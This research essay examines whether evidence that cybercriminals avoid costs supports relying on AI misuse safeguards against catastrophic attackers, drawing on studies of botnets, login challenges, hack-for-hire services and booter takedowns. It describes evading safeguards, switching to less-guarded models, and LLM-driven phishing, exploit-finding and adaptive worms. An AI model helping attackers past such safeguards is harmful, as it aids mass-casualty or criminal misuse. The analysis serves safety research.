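# Does evidence that cybercriminals avoid costs tell us anything about catastrophic misuse of AI?

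## What does it mean for an attacker to be sensitive to cost?

Researchers who study the economics of cybercrime work out what attacks cost and earn, and try to explain why criminals don't rob most of the people they technically could. They have broadly found that most attackers want money and that modest expenses deter many of them. AI developers worry about catastrophic misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an AI system to help cause mass casualties or comparable damage. They try to prevent this partly by making such help slow and expensive to get, and the cybercrime finding seems to support this approach.

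1. Most attackers want profit.
2. Small added costs make many attacks unprofitable, so the attackers don't bother.
3. Safeguards on AI systems add costs.
4. Therefore safeguards keep the risk of misuse low.

Step 1 has solid support as a statement about ordinary computer crime. The telecoms company Verizon counts security incidents each year, and its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 31,000, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches. *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a digest by the security firm Positive Technologies, reports that money was the primary motive in 88 percent and espionage in 13 percent. But these figures describe people who commit breaches, so we can't infer from them how the rare person who wants mass death would weigh an extra month of work.

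Step 2 no longer holds for that person, because unprofitability is a reason to stop only for someone who wants profit. An attacker who wants to kill people may still care about time, money and danger, but how much he cares is an open question, and we can't answer it by calculating profits. Step 3 still holds, since a filter takes up a zealot's time just as it does a thief's. Step 4 is unsupported until someone supplies a new step 2.

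Cost-sensitivity is how much less likely an attacker is to attempt an attack, or to persist with it, when it requires more money, time or risk. It comes in degrees. A fanatic who would spend five years on a plot but not ten is sensitive to cost, but few safeguards would add enough time to deter them.

### The rational-choice condition

A standard economic model of an offender's decision goes back to an essay by Gary Becker, first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals have the same basic motivation as other people but face different benefits and costs. The model doesn't require offenders to be well informed or good at arithmetic.

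A compact version comes from a study of aircraft hijackings by three criminologists, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*. A crime becomes more likely when

p × benefit > (1 − p) × cost

Here p is the chance of success as the offender sees it, so a false rumour of better security lowers p, while a secret improvement leaves it unchanged. Success also has to be defined by the offender's own aims. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted a hijacking as unsuccessful if the hijackers died or were taken into custody immediately on landing. Dugan and colleagues point out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 count as a failure under this rule, but the hijackers would have put p fairly high by their own definition of success.

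The benefit is whatever the offender gets from succeeding, and it need not be money. Dugan and colleagues list political recognition alongside monetary gain, and Becker defines the income from an offence as "monetary plus psychic". The cost is what the offender loses by failing, mainly punishment, so it is weighted by 1 − p. For an attacker who plans to die, the threat of prison adds almost nothing to this cost.

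One thing is missing for the present purpose. An attacker also spends time and money before he knows how the attempt will end, and he doesn't get them back if it works. A fuller condition adds that spending to the right-hand side:

p × benefit > (1 − p) × cost + effort

AI safeguards can change every part of this except the benefit. A filter that blocks some answers lowers p, and the hours an attacker spends looking for a way around it add to the effort. A threat to report a user to the police raises the cost of failure.

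Criminals sell access to computers they have broken into, and Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* puts the going rate at roughly $100 to $180 per thousand machines in developed markets. A hypothetical seller hopes for the full $180, thinks he has a one in two chance of success, and would lose $60 worth of tools and accounts if he failed (every figure but the price is invented). His expected gain is $90 and his expected loss is $30, so he goes ahead. If a new safeguard adds $100 worth of effort, his expected loss rises to $130, which is more than his expected gain, so he gives up the plan.

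Suppose a second attacker wants the same thousand machines to knock the website of a government he hates off the internet. He has the same chances, the same $60 at risk and the same $100 of effort, so he too will attack if success is worth more than $260 to him. The machines still sell for $180, but that price is unrelated to his reasons for wanting them. He may value silencing the site at $200 or at $200,000. If he attacks, an observer learns only that the figure was above $260. By contrast, an analyst could have looked up the price of the machines and predicted that $100 of effort would stop the seller.

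This is why an economic theory of unprofitable attacks can explain so much about thieves, and why Herley applies it only to them. Traditional security design assumes an attacker who keeps trying until he gets in or runs out of methods. Herley instead assumes one who needs the average gain to exceed the cost, and notes that this limit would vanish if the gain were infinite or the cost zero. Ideological attackers may not all see the gain as infinite, since people abandon causes, get bored and get frightened. But their gain is harder to measure, because it has no market price and has to be inferred from what they do.

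### The vocabulary of AI safeguards

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes misuse safeguards as technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions from an AI system. In this report, the term covers anything that stops or slows such users, including refusal training, input and output filters, identity checks and account bans. The evasion cost is the time or money an attacker must spend to get harmful help despite these safeguards.

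Willingness to pay is the most time, money or risk an attacker will accept before giving up on an attempt. Suppose a project would take ten weeks with an AI system that answered everything, and safeguards add four weeks. Someone willing to spend twelve weeks would quit, while someone willing to spend two years would just finish four weeks later. The evasion cost is the same for both, so a developer who measures only evasion cost cannot know how much misuse to expect.

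Uplift is how much an AI system increases risk, or an attacker's chance of success, compared with what it would be without the system. If a certain kind of plot has a 1 percent chance of working with textbooks and search engines and a 3 percent chance with an unprotected AI system, the uplift is two percentage points. Safeguards that lower the 3 percent to 1.5 percent reduce the uplift to half a percentage point. They don't affect the original 1 percent, because attackers have that chance without the AI system.

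A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write the top claim first and then break it into smaller claims that somebody can check. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant, and it combines all the quantities above. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents its central model as a way to estimate how far the barriers "actually dissuade real-world misuse". The estimate of willingness to pay in that model comes from experts on the threat, not from crime data. The four-step inference is appealing because attackers' responses to cost are at least on record in cybercrime, so a reader may look there to check the experts' estimate.

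### Deterrence, prevention and displacement

A safeguard can lower the number of successful attacks in different ways, so "dissuade" is a loose word for what it does. Deterrence means a would-be attacker decides not to try because the expected cost or risk is too high. Prevention means he tries and fails. Displacement means he switches to another target, method or supplier when his first choice becomes harder.

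A safeguard can prevent an attack without deterring the attacker from trying. For example, a man who hasn't heard of airport metal detectors, or who thinks he can beat them, may bring a gun and have it taken away by the guards. Minor's 1975 study of hijacking found no major deterrent effect from control programmes before 1973, but it found a preventive effect in 1973 and 1974, after airports had introduced baggage screening and metal detectors. Dugan and colleagues, who summarise the study, criticise it for offering no systematic statistical test, so it is more useful as an illustration of the distinction than as proof of the result. They don't separate the two effects in their own data either, which is hard to do because people who are deterred from trying leave no record.

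What a developer needs to know depends on whether a safeguard is meant to deter attackers or to prevent attacks from succeeding. Deterrence requires that the attacker hear about the safeguard and take it seriously, and it also depends on how badly he wants the result. Prevention can work whatever he believes, so a filter that no one outside the company knows about may stop every plot that encounters it, even though it can't deter anyone. A weak filter that people believe is strong might deter cautious attackers and then fail against the first person to test it.

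A third kind of attacker falls between these two. He starts, meets more trouble than he expected and gives up. He was not deterred at the outset, and he might have succeeded with more patience. What matters in his case is persistence, which is measured by willingness to pay. Clymer and colleagues build their model around this case. They assume a fixed number of attempts per year, so any drop in risk has to come from attempts that run out of time. The model therefore leaves out any benefit from safeguards deterring people from starting.

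Displacement can cancel either effect. Becker noted that offenders substitute one offence for another as penalties change. With AI systems, the obvious substitute is a competitor's product. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Leaderboard* that terrorists stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model that will help them. The first model's developer would then see fewer harmful requests and could honestly report that its safeguards worked, while the total danger stayed about the same. Displacement matters less when the next-best option is much worse, because switching to it still sets the attacker back.

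### Motive and resources

Calling attackers "sophisticated" or "determined" tends to confuse their motive with their resources, which vary separately. Motive is what the attacker wants, either to make a profit or to advance a cause. Resources are the money, skilled people and time the attacker has available. Combining motive and resources gives four types of attacker. The examples include a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by one operator.

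| | Few resources | Many resources |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | "D.B. Cooper", who hijacked a US airliner in 1971, extorted $200,000 and parachuted away | The owners of a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned them about $2.7 million |
| Ideology | Three men with pistols and a grenade who hijacked an Air France airliner over Beirut in 1980 to draw attention to a missing religious leader | Al-Qaeda, whose hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001 |

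Dugan and colleagues discuss the hijackings, and Herley discusses the botnet. These categories are rough, and real attackers can fit more than one. Cooper threatened to blow up an aircraft full of people, so a profit motive doesn't guarantee harmless intentions. States can also have mixed motives. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports from Verizon's 2025 edition that state-sponsored attackers had espionage as a motive in 74 percent of incidents and money in 28 percent. These shares total more than 100 percent, so some incidents had both motives. Espionage is not ideology, but the two are alike in the way that matters here, since no market price measures what a stolen military plan is worth to the government that wanted it.

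In the rational-choice condition, an attacker's motive determines the benefit of an attack, while resources determine how much a given cost matters and whether the attacker can meet it at all. A well-resourced group that wants money may easily afford a $5,000 expense but still turn down a job that would lose $5,000. *Security Without Detection* (2025), a proposal to protect small networked devices by raising attackers' costs, illustrates how much resources alone can matter. By its estimates, the defence deters profit-driven attackers who value the target at less than $10,000, but not states, for whom one more attempt costs almost nothing.

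The poor ideologue might gladly spend $100,000 on his cause, but he doesn't have it. A large enough evasion cost will stop him only because he can't afford it, and he will be back if he finds a backer or a cheaper route. A developer can therefore learn little about him from evidence that thieves lose interest when margins shrink. Yet the published safety case is about attackers like him. Clymer and colleagues restrict their claims to novice actors, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who fall in the left-hand column of the table. Research on profit-seeking cybercriminals covers the top row. The two overlap only on the small-time criminal who is after money, and he has the least reason of anyone in the table to want a massacre.

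## Why do most possible cyberattacks never happen?

In 2010 close to two billion people used the internet, many of them without even basic security precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm in a given year. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, described this puzzle in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). He and his colleague Dinei Florêncio offered a general answer in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They argued that many attacks that would work on somebody would lose money if a criminal tried them on everybody. This argument provides much of the theoretical support for the belief that small costs deter cybercriminals.

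### An attack has to pay on average

One reason most possible cyberattacks never happen is that there are too few attackers to target everyone. Herley points out that even if there were two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers, users would outnumber them 1,000 to one. Security engineers often judge a system by its weakest link, so they would call a bank account insecure if it opens for anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog, however strong its other protections are. This is a fair way to assess one account facing one determined attacker, but it can't describe every user's situation at once.

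Florêncio and Herley look instead at whether an attack makes money for the attacker. A thief who wants to rob people by learning their dogs' names doesn't know in advance which accounts will open, so he has to research a great many people and spend wages or his own time on each search. Most searches bring in nothing, because the person has no dog, chose a better password, or has no money. The money from the few accounts he opens has to cover all the searches. Florêncio and Herley judge that finding out the dogs' names of a million users would cost far more than the names are worth. A thief could easily rob one person whose password is "Rex", but he would lose money if he tried the same attack on everyone.

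An attacker who targets many users at once faces a "sum-of-effort" defence, in which his income depends on the users' combined efforts to protect themselves. Careful users lower his average gain, which gives careless users some protection. Herley's condition for profit is E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain across all attacks, including failures, and C is the cost, including that of finding victims and turning access into cash.

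Whether a fraud is profitable can depend on a few cents per user. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 falls for a fraud and loses $5,000, so the criminal's expected gain is $0.05 per user. If the fraud costs $0.04 per user to run, a criminal who tries it on a million people spends $40,000 and collects about $50,000 from about ten victims. If it costs $0.10 per user, he spends $100,000 to collect the same amount, even though just as many people fall for it. Someone paid $10 an hour earns the extra $0.06 in about 22 seconds, so a single step that requires a person to look at each user can be enough to make the fraud unprofitable.

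### Scalable and targeted attacks

The cost per user depends largely on whether the attack needs fresh work for each person. In a scalable attack, such as mass phishing emails or a self-spreading worm, reaching twice as many users costs much less than twice as much. Herley writes this as C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N users. A targeted attack needs separate effort for each user, so its cost grows in proportion to their number. In one such fraud, a criminal takes over an email account, pretends that its owner is stranded in London and asks the owner's friends for money. He has to keep up a conversation with every friend who answers.

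Most kinds of attack don't scale, and those that do are hard to hide. A criminal can't contact a million people without being noticed, so defenders learn to block him and rivals copy his method. A targeted attacker attracts less attention, but he reaches far fewer people and has to earn much more from each. Herley argued in 2010 that victims this valuable exist because wealth and fame are concentrated among a few people. The same concentration gives the attacker a reason to ignore almost everybody else, since time spent on an ordinary person lowers his average return.

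An attacker still has to find the few users worth attacking, and this gets harder faster than one might expect as they become rarer. In an example with invented numbers, there are a million users, and a targeted attack takes $100 of work and pays $2,000 when it succeeds. At least one attempt in 20 must then succeed for the attacker to break even. A user is viable if the attack would work on him and bring in the $2,000. The attacker can't see who is viable, so he relies on profiles. A loose profile fits half of the viable users and 1 in 200 of the others. A strict one fits only 5 percent of the viable users, but just 1 in 20,000 of the others.

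| Viable users | Profile | People attacked | Victims | Cost | Takings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Loose | 5,495 | 500 | $549,500 | $1,000,000 | $450,500 profit |
| 100 | Loose | 5,050 | 50 | $505,000 | $100,000 | $405,000 loss |
| 100 | Strict | 55 | 5 | $5,500 | $10,000 | $4,500 profit |

When viable users become ten times rarer, the loose profile selects so many unviable users that the attacker has to switch to the strict one. But the strict profile misses 95 percent of the remaining viable users. His profit falls to a hundredth of what it was, and he never contacts 95 people he could have robbed.

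Herley derives the general rule from Bayes' theorem. If a fraction d of users is viable and the attacker needs a fraction T of his attempts to succeed, he needs a profile that is about T/d times as common among viable users as among the rest. If 1 user in 10,000 is viable and 1 attempt in 20 must succeed, the profile must be about 500 times as common. A positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. Doctors have had decades of data, while a criminal has to find many victims before he can learn what distinguishes them.

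One of Herley's illustrations overstates how hard it is for an attacker to find viable targets. He imagines a signal that is right 90 percent of the time when 1 user in 100 is viable, and says it would be right only 0.09 percent of the time if 1 in 100,000 were. This figure comes from an approximation that works only when the resulting probabilities are small. The full formula gives about 0.9 percent, which is ten times higher, but the attacker would still lose money if he needed one success in 20 to break even.

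### Getting paid

Breaking in doesn't by itself make a criminal any money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with stolen passwords needs "money mules", people who accept the reversible transfer and send the money on in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley concludes that thieves are limited more by the supply of mules than by the supply of passwords, and that this is why stolen bank logins reportedly sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

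Herley's figures are old. He put the yearly revenue of all the world's spammers at tens of millions of dollars, and he mentioned ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, as one more possible strategy. Ransomware has since become one of the most popular ways to make money from a break-in. The victim pays the criminal directly, and Bitcoin has made illicit payments easier. This growth fits Herley's theory, which implies that attacks should spread when getting paid becomes easier. It also means we can't use the small sums he reported to estimate how much cybercrime there is today.

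An attacker with a political aim can skip this stage. Suppose he wants to expose members of a party he hates by publishing their emails. He faces the same costs as the unsuccessful fraudster, $0.10 for each of a million members, and will get into about ten accounts. The fraudster decided not to spend $100,000 because ten victims would bring in only $50,000. The activist isn't trying to make money, so his decision depends on what success is worth to him and whether he can raise the money. The same was true of the man who wanted to silence a government website.

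An attacker who needs only one embarrassing mailbox can stop at his first success, which will take 100,000 attempts on average and cost about $10,000. A fraudster who stopped there would have spent $10,000 to steal $5,000. Florêncio and Herley's sum-of-effort argument depends on the attacker needing income from all the users he attacks. If he needs only one way in, security again depends on the weakest link.

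In the journal version of his article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley describes a real attack that hackers carried out for no financial gain. They spent several hours breaking into the accounts of Mat Honan, a journalist at *Wired*, and then wiped several of his devices. Honan considered himself lucky that they hadn't gone after his bank account. Herley thinks he was almost certainly wrong, because someone who wanted money would have got very little for those hours of work. Herley leaves it to future research to determine which targets are most at risk from attackers who aren't after money.

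### The work-averse attacker

Florêncio and Herley explain a pattern that people had already noticed, and other causes, such as spam filters and banks' fraud checks, probably contribute to it. A harder test is to derive predictions from the attacker's costs and compare them with records of actual attacks. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) did this for the software flaws that criminals use. Public databases listed about 50,000 flaws, and earlier research had found that web attackers were using only about 100 of them.

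One explanation is that nearly all the cost of a reliable exploit, the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, comes from the skilled work of building it. Running an existing exploit costs very little, so an attacker who already has one that works has little reason to pay for another.

His exploit loses value as people update their computers. If a share θ of N computers has the flaw at the start and owners fix it at rate λ, then N · θ · e^(−λt) computers are still open to attack after time t. At some point a new exploit becomes worth its cost. Allodi and colleagues calculate the best moment to introduce it as

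T* = (1/δ) · ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · Δθ · N]

Here C is the cost of building the new exploit, r is the revenue from each computer, Δθ is the additional share of computers the exploit would open to attack, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The attacker waits longer if the exploit costs more to build, and acts sooner if each computer brings in more revenue or the exploit opens a larger additional share of computers.

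Three predictions follow from the model. Mass attackers will use only one vulnerability per software version, because a second would let them reach hardly any more computers. They will mostly choose vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit. And they will be slow to adopt new ones, typically waiting more than 100 days.

To test this, Allodi and colleagues used records from the security company Symantec, which had followed more than a million computers for up to three years. The data set, which they collected in 2013, has about 2.3 million rows, each describing a pair of successive attacks on similar computers. They checked whether the second attack used the same vulnerability as the first.

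Repeats of the same vulnerability were the most common pattern for every type of software. About 20 percent of attacks that came 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. A second vulnerability in the same software version was usually the rarest choice, which fits the first prediction, though for server software the difference was too small to be sure of. Internet Explorer was an exception because of a single pair of flaws whose exploits were essentially identical except for the variable names. The model can account for this case because the second exploit took almost no work to make, but the researchers came up with that explanation after seeing the result.

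The data support the general pattern much better than they support precise forecasts. The linear regressions account for at most 13 percent of the variation in the number of computers attacked. Symantec's records also don't include who built an exploit, what it cost or how much it earned, so the researchers used official ratings of a flaw's complexity and severity as substitutes.

A shortage of skilled people could produce the same pattern. If only a handful of programmers can write good exploits, criminals will reuse old ones because there are no others to buy. But Allodi and colleagues cite his study of a Russian cybercrime market as evidence that several sellers compete and that their exploits stay in use for a long time, which suggests that the trade doesn't depend on a few overworked specialists. They are less sure whether criminals struggle to find suppliers and business partners, which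 they say could also slow the arrival of new exploits.

All of this is about mass attackers, who want many computers and don't much care which. The model leaves out the specialised groups that study one valuable target and build tools for it. Allodi and colleagues allow the attacker's revenue to be admiration on a hacker forum instead of money, and presumably it could also be political success. A zealot may therefore be as reluctant as a thief to build a new tool while the old one works. But the attacker in this model does build a new exploit once the old one stops serving him, provided the result is worth the effort. The Symantec data therefore show that attackers take the easy route while there is one, but are much weaker evidence of how many would give up if the easy routes closed.

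### Does AI change the sums?

Every result so far depends on the cost of attacking, and AI may be lowering it. If automation cut the cost of the fraud in the first example from $0.10 to $0.01 per user, the $50,000 loss would become a $40,000 profit. The fraud would also become profitable in populations where victims are scarcer, because the criminal would need only one victim in every 500,000 users to break even, rather than one in every 50,000.

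In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a similar calculation to consider how large language models (LLMs) will affect cybercrime. They calculate an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit. Until now, they argue, criminals have had to choose between attacking a million people in the same way and studying a few closely, because studying people takes human labour. An LLM can read each victim's files and adapt the attack without that labour.

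Researchers tested a model on a collection of half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The model read each employee's correspondence and correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague. A criminal could use this for blackmail, which might bring in more than the usual demand for payment to unlock files. But running the model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee, and most employees would have had no such secret.

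Carlini and colleagues also had a model look for flaws in 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Human attackers rarely bother with such little-used software. The model reported 54 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed 19, including three of high severity. The computing cost $270. The three serious flaws exposed fewer than 3,000 users in total, so the search cost at least $0.09 per exposed user, not counting the cost of checking the reports, building an exploit or stealing anything. The researchers concluded that such attacks were probably not yet profitable but would become so as prices fell.

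At least some steps of a cyberattack have become cheaper. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used public social media data to generate deceptive emails tailored to individual people for $0.002 to $0.004 each, or at most $4,000 for a million. Herley had classed this kind of attack as impossible to scale because somebody had to research each victim. The paper infers that large-scale attacks are now financially trivial, but its figure covers only the writing. A criminal still has to gather the personal data, get the emails past spam filters and extract money from those who reply.

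*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a self-spreading program that works out a separate attack for each system it meets. Worms used to be the standard example of a scalable attack, which treats every target alike. If criminals can run such programs cheaply, the distinction between scalable and targeted attacks matters much less, and ordinary users lose much of the protection they had because they weren't worth studying individually.

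AI's effect on the number of attacks may differ between types of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a model to estimate how AI changes the yearly number of attacks, which is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes. The largest estimated increases are in a phishing scenario and a data-breach scenario. For espionage by highly capable attackers who use current AI, the estimated number of attacks falls.

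Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tests AI models for hacking ability, doubts that cheaper tools will lead to a sudden surge in attacks. He wrote *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* in response to the alarm over Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. He notes that people made similar forecasts about other AI tools, and that convincing chatbots, AI voices and faked videos are now almost free. If attacks rose whenever capabilities did, these tools should already have caused a large increase in fraud and disinformation, but Saxe sees much less of either than the forecasters expected. He argues that new exploits don't help most attackers, because they can already get what they want through simple phishing, stolen passwords and old vulnerabilities. Allodi and colleagues' model implies the same for as long as the old methods keep working.

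Saxe also thinks the way criminals organise themselves slows them down. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, he describes ransomware gangs as businesses that take up new technology at their own pace, and sees no reason why a gang in Belarus should adopt AI faster than the consulting firm Deloitte. One group builds the malicious software, another sells access to company networks, and a third carries out the extortion, so a better tool for one job doesn't automatically speed up the others.

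Evidence from criminals' own conversations partly supports Herley. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption. Criminals who could already program used AI to check and write ordinary code, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts. AI made the most difference in businesses that had already automated much of their work, such as social media bots and some romance scams. They also describe the dull parts of the trade, such as administration, customer service and cashing out, as a major obstacle to growth, which is a more general form of Herley's point about money mules. The study doesn't cover organised crime groups or states, and the forum posts show what people were doing some months before the research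 came out.

A reader replied to Saxe's essay that losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center had risen from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. That fivefold increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that little has happened, but the reader describes a steady rise since 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't be the whole cause. Saxe himself doesn't expect the calm to last. In the interview he suggests that AI might make criminals three times as productive, as he thinks it has done for programmers, and he advises governments to prepare for attackers who control large numbers of AI agents.

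The main weakness of Saxe's argument as a way to predict misuse is that it concerns people who already attack. Schneier (2026) argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that AI lets people do damage without understanding computers, which increases the number of potential attackers. Ready-made hacking tools had the same effect earlier, on a smaller scale. The new attackers may not resemble today's criminals. A gang that earns a good living from phishing has little need for a new method, but someone who wanted to shut down a hospital and lacked the skill has had no way to do it. Saxe allows for this in the interview. He is unsure how much AI will help the strongest state hacking programmes, which already have talented staff. He thinks weaker states and armed groups such as Hezbollah might gain more, because AI agents could do work that they would otherwise have to spend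 a decade training people to do.

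## Do added costs reduce cybercrime in practice?

Nearly nine in ten breaches in Verizon's 2026 figures had a financial motive, so any study that counts attacks after making them more expensive will mostly measure how people who want money respond. Positive Technologies reports that organised crime groups made up 87 percent of attackers from outside the victim's organisation, and state-linked groups 15 percent.

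The espionage share is much less certain than the financial share. It was 13 percent in the 2026 edition, but ASIS reports 17 percent for the edition before, an increase of 163 percent from the previous review. Verizon's researchers attributed that increase mainly to espionage cases that had become public, and thought international political tension may have contributed. So the figure depends partly on which cases become public.

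Spies are also harder to notice. A ransomware gang has to tell its victims about the attack to get paid, while a spy wants to stay undetected. Suppose investigators hear about 90 percent of breaches for money but only 30 percent of breaches for espionage (both rates are invented). A recorded split of 88 to 13 would then mean that espionage was behind about 31 percent of breaches. Money would still be the most common motive, but by a much smaller margin. We also can't read these figures as shares of attackers, because they count breaches and one gang can commit hundreds.

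### What a login challenge stops

If someone types the right password from an unfamiliar device or country, Google may ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how often these challenges kept hijackers out in early 2018. The study sorted the hijackers into three groups, which makes it the closest that cybercrime research comes to testing how protection weakens as attackers become more determined.

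Bots try stolen or guessed passwords automatically on enormous numbers of accounts. Phishers trick people into typing their passwords into a fake page. Targeted attackers go after one particular person. The researchers had 300,000 challenges that Google had shown to bots, 50,867 that it had shown to phishers, and 453 that it had shown to targeted attackers, who were trying to get into 214 accounts. For each kind of challenge they calculated

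prevention rate = 1 − (challenges passed / challenges shown)

| Challenge | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "Yes" on the owner's phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Enter a code from a text message | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Enter a code from a backup email account | 100% ± 1 | 92% ± 3 | too few cases |
| Name the backup email address | 73% ± 2 | 68% ± 1 | 79% ± 26 |
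| Give the owner's phone number | 100% ± 16 | 26% ± 1 | 50% ± 20 |
| Say where the owner last logged in | 100% ± 28 | 10% ± 2 | too few cases |

Targeted attackers got past text-message codes 24 percent of the time and phishers only 4 percent, a difference far too large to be chance. Phone prompts also seem to have failed more often against targeted attackers, 10 percent of the time compared with 1 percent for phishers, but the margin of error is wide enough that the real difference could be very small.

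Doerfler and colleagues think the targeted attackers did better because they had more sophisticated tools and more time for each victim. Their data can't separate these two advantages. A skilled attacker who gives up easily could succeed as often as a clumsy one who never gives up, so the drop from 96 to 76 percent doesn't measure determination alone. We also don't know what the targeted attackers wanted, and some may have been after money.

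Whether a challenge stopped phishers depended heavily on what it asked for. A fake page can collect the victim's phone number and location along with the password, so challenges that asked for those stopped few phishers. Getting a code that Google has just sent to the victim's phone is much harder, because the phisher usually has to persuade the victim to hand it over. The code is a small nuisance for the account's owner but can be nearly impossible for a thief in another country to get, so we can't cite the high prevention rates as evidence that small costs are enough.

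The rates also count attackers as stopped whether they tried a challenge and failed, left the page, or skipped the challenge in the hope of an easier one. Phishers skipped 38 percent of text-message codes, while targeted attackers skipped only 12 percent, which suggests that targeted attackers were more willing to attempt the harder task. But the two groups skipped phone prompts about equally often. The perfect scores against bots probably overstate the challenges' effectiveness, since some bots only check whether a password works and never try to go further.

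Phishers had stolen valid passwords for 400,000 Google accounts in the study, but only about a fifth of the accounts showed any new sign-in during the following weeks. This looks more like reluctance to attack at all. Some phishers may have saved the passwords for later or wanted them for a different website, but the pattern fits Herley's view that criminals have more stolen passwords than they can profitably use.

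Over a longer run of attempts, Google's defences as a whole blocked more than 99.99 percent of bot attacks and protected 92 percent of the phished accounts. Doerfler and colleagues give no percentage for targeted attacks because they had so few. Successful targeted attacks took one to nine challenges, and attackers who failed went through as many as twelve before they stopped.

### The price of one mailbox

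People who lack the skill or patience for a targeted attack can hire someone to carry it out. In *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues posed as customers of 27 services that offered to break into email accounts. The victims were invented people with real Gmail accounts, each with a website and a friend or colleague whom the hackers could impersonate. Google took part and recorded the login attempts. Ten services never answered, nine turned the work down, three were scams, and five attacked.

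Every account had text-message codes switched on, which affected the hackers' methods and prices. One service began with a fake login page that collected only the password. When Google asked for a code, the service asked its customer for the victim's phone number, sent more emails, and directed the victim to a new page that also collected the code. It had advertised a price of $123 but charged $383. Mirian and colleagues say several factors changed prices during the negotiations, most of all the codes.

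The researchers also tracked the services' advertised prices from January 2017. One service's price for a Gmail account rose from $123 to $384 by October 2018, after briefly peaking at $461. Two other services didn't change their prices. The researchers suspect that better defences explain part of the increase, but a shrinking market could have the same effect, because a service with fewer customers has to recover more of its fixed costs from each one.

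A price like this is a rough market measure of evasion cost, which is rare in research on crime. But we can't tell from it how many customers $384 deterred without knowing how many accounts the services attacked at each price, and the study has only a total. Google recognised the automated tools that the three most capable services used, and found that they had targeted 372 accounts in seven months of 2018, or about 13 a week. This is a minimum, because some victims never typed in a password and so left no trace. Ready-made phishing kits, by comparison, affect more than 12 million people a year. Perhaps few people will pay over $300 to read one particular person's email, but demand may have been low at $100 too.

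The hired hackers were persistent. They tried each account a median of seven times before they got in or gave up, and they managed to produce a valid text-message code for 34 percent of accounts. This is much lower than simple arithmetic would suggest. If every attempt had the same 24 percent chance of success as in the study by Doerfler and colleagues, and if each attempt were independent of the last, the chance of at least one success in seven would be

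1 − 0.76⁷ ≈ 0.85

The two studies cover different attackers, so the comparison is loose, but the gap between 85 and 34 percent is large. A likely reason is that some people are much harder to fool than others, so an attacker who fails with someone once will probably fail with them again. Persistence still helps, but less than the success rate on a single try would suggest.

We don't know why the real customers wanted those 372 mailboxes. The hackers wanted to be paid, and they kept working for days on accounts that an ordinary thief would have ignored. A customer with a political or personal grudge and enough money can therefore get the same effort from people interested only in profit.

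### When the police close the shop

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, and many of their customers are young people who want to disconnect opponents from online games. Police have repeatedly acted against booters, which gives researchers an unusually good chance to study what happens when a crime suddenly becomes less convenient.

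*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) measured the effect of police action up to 2019. It counted attacks with honeypots, decoy machines that look useful to attackers and record what they do, and checked the results against the running totals that booters publish to attract customers. It then fitted a statistical model that predicted weekly attacks from the long-term trend and the time of year, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the prediction. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used similar models on four datasets to study a larger international operation that began in December 2022.

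| Event | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man for offences linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, and other police action, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
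| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| First wave of the international operation, 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | about 6 weeks |
| Second wave, 13 domains, May 2023 | no clear fall | – |

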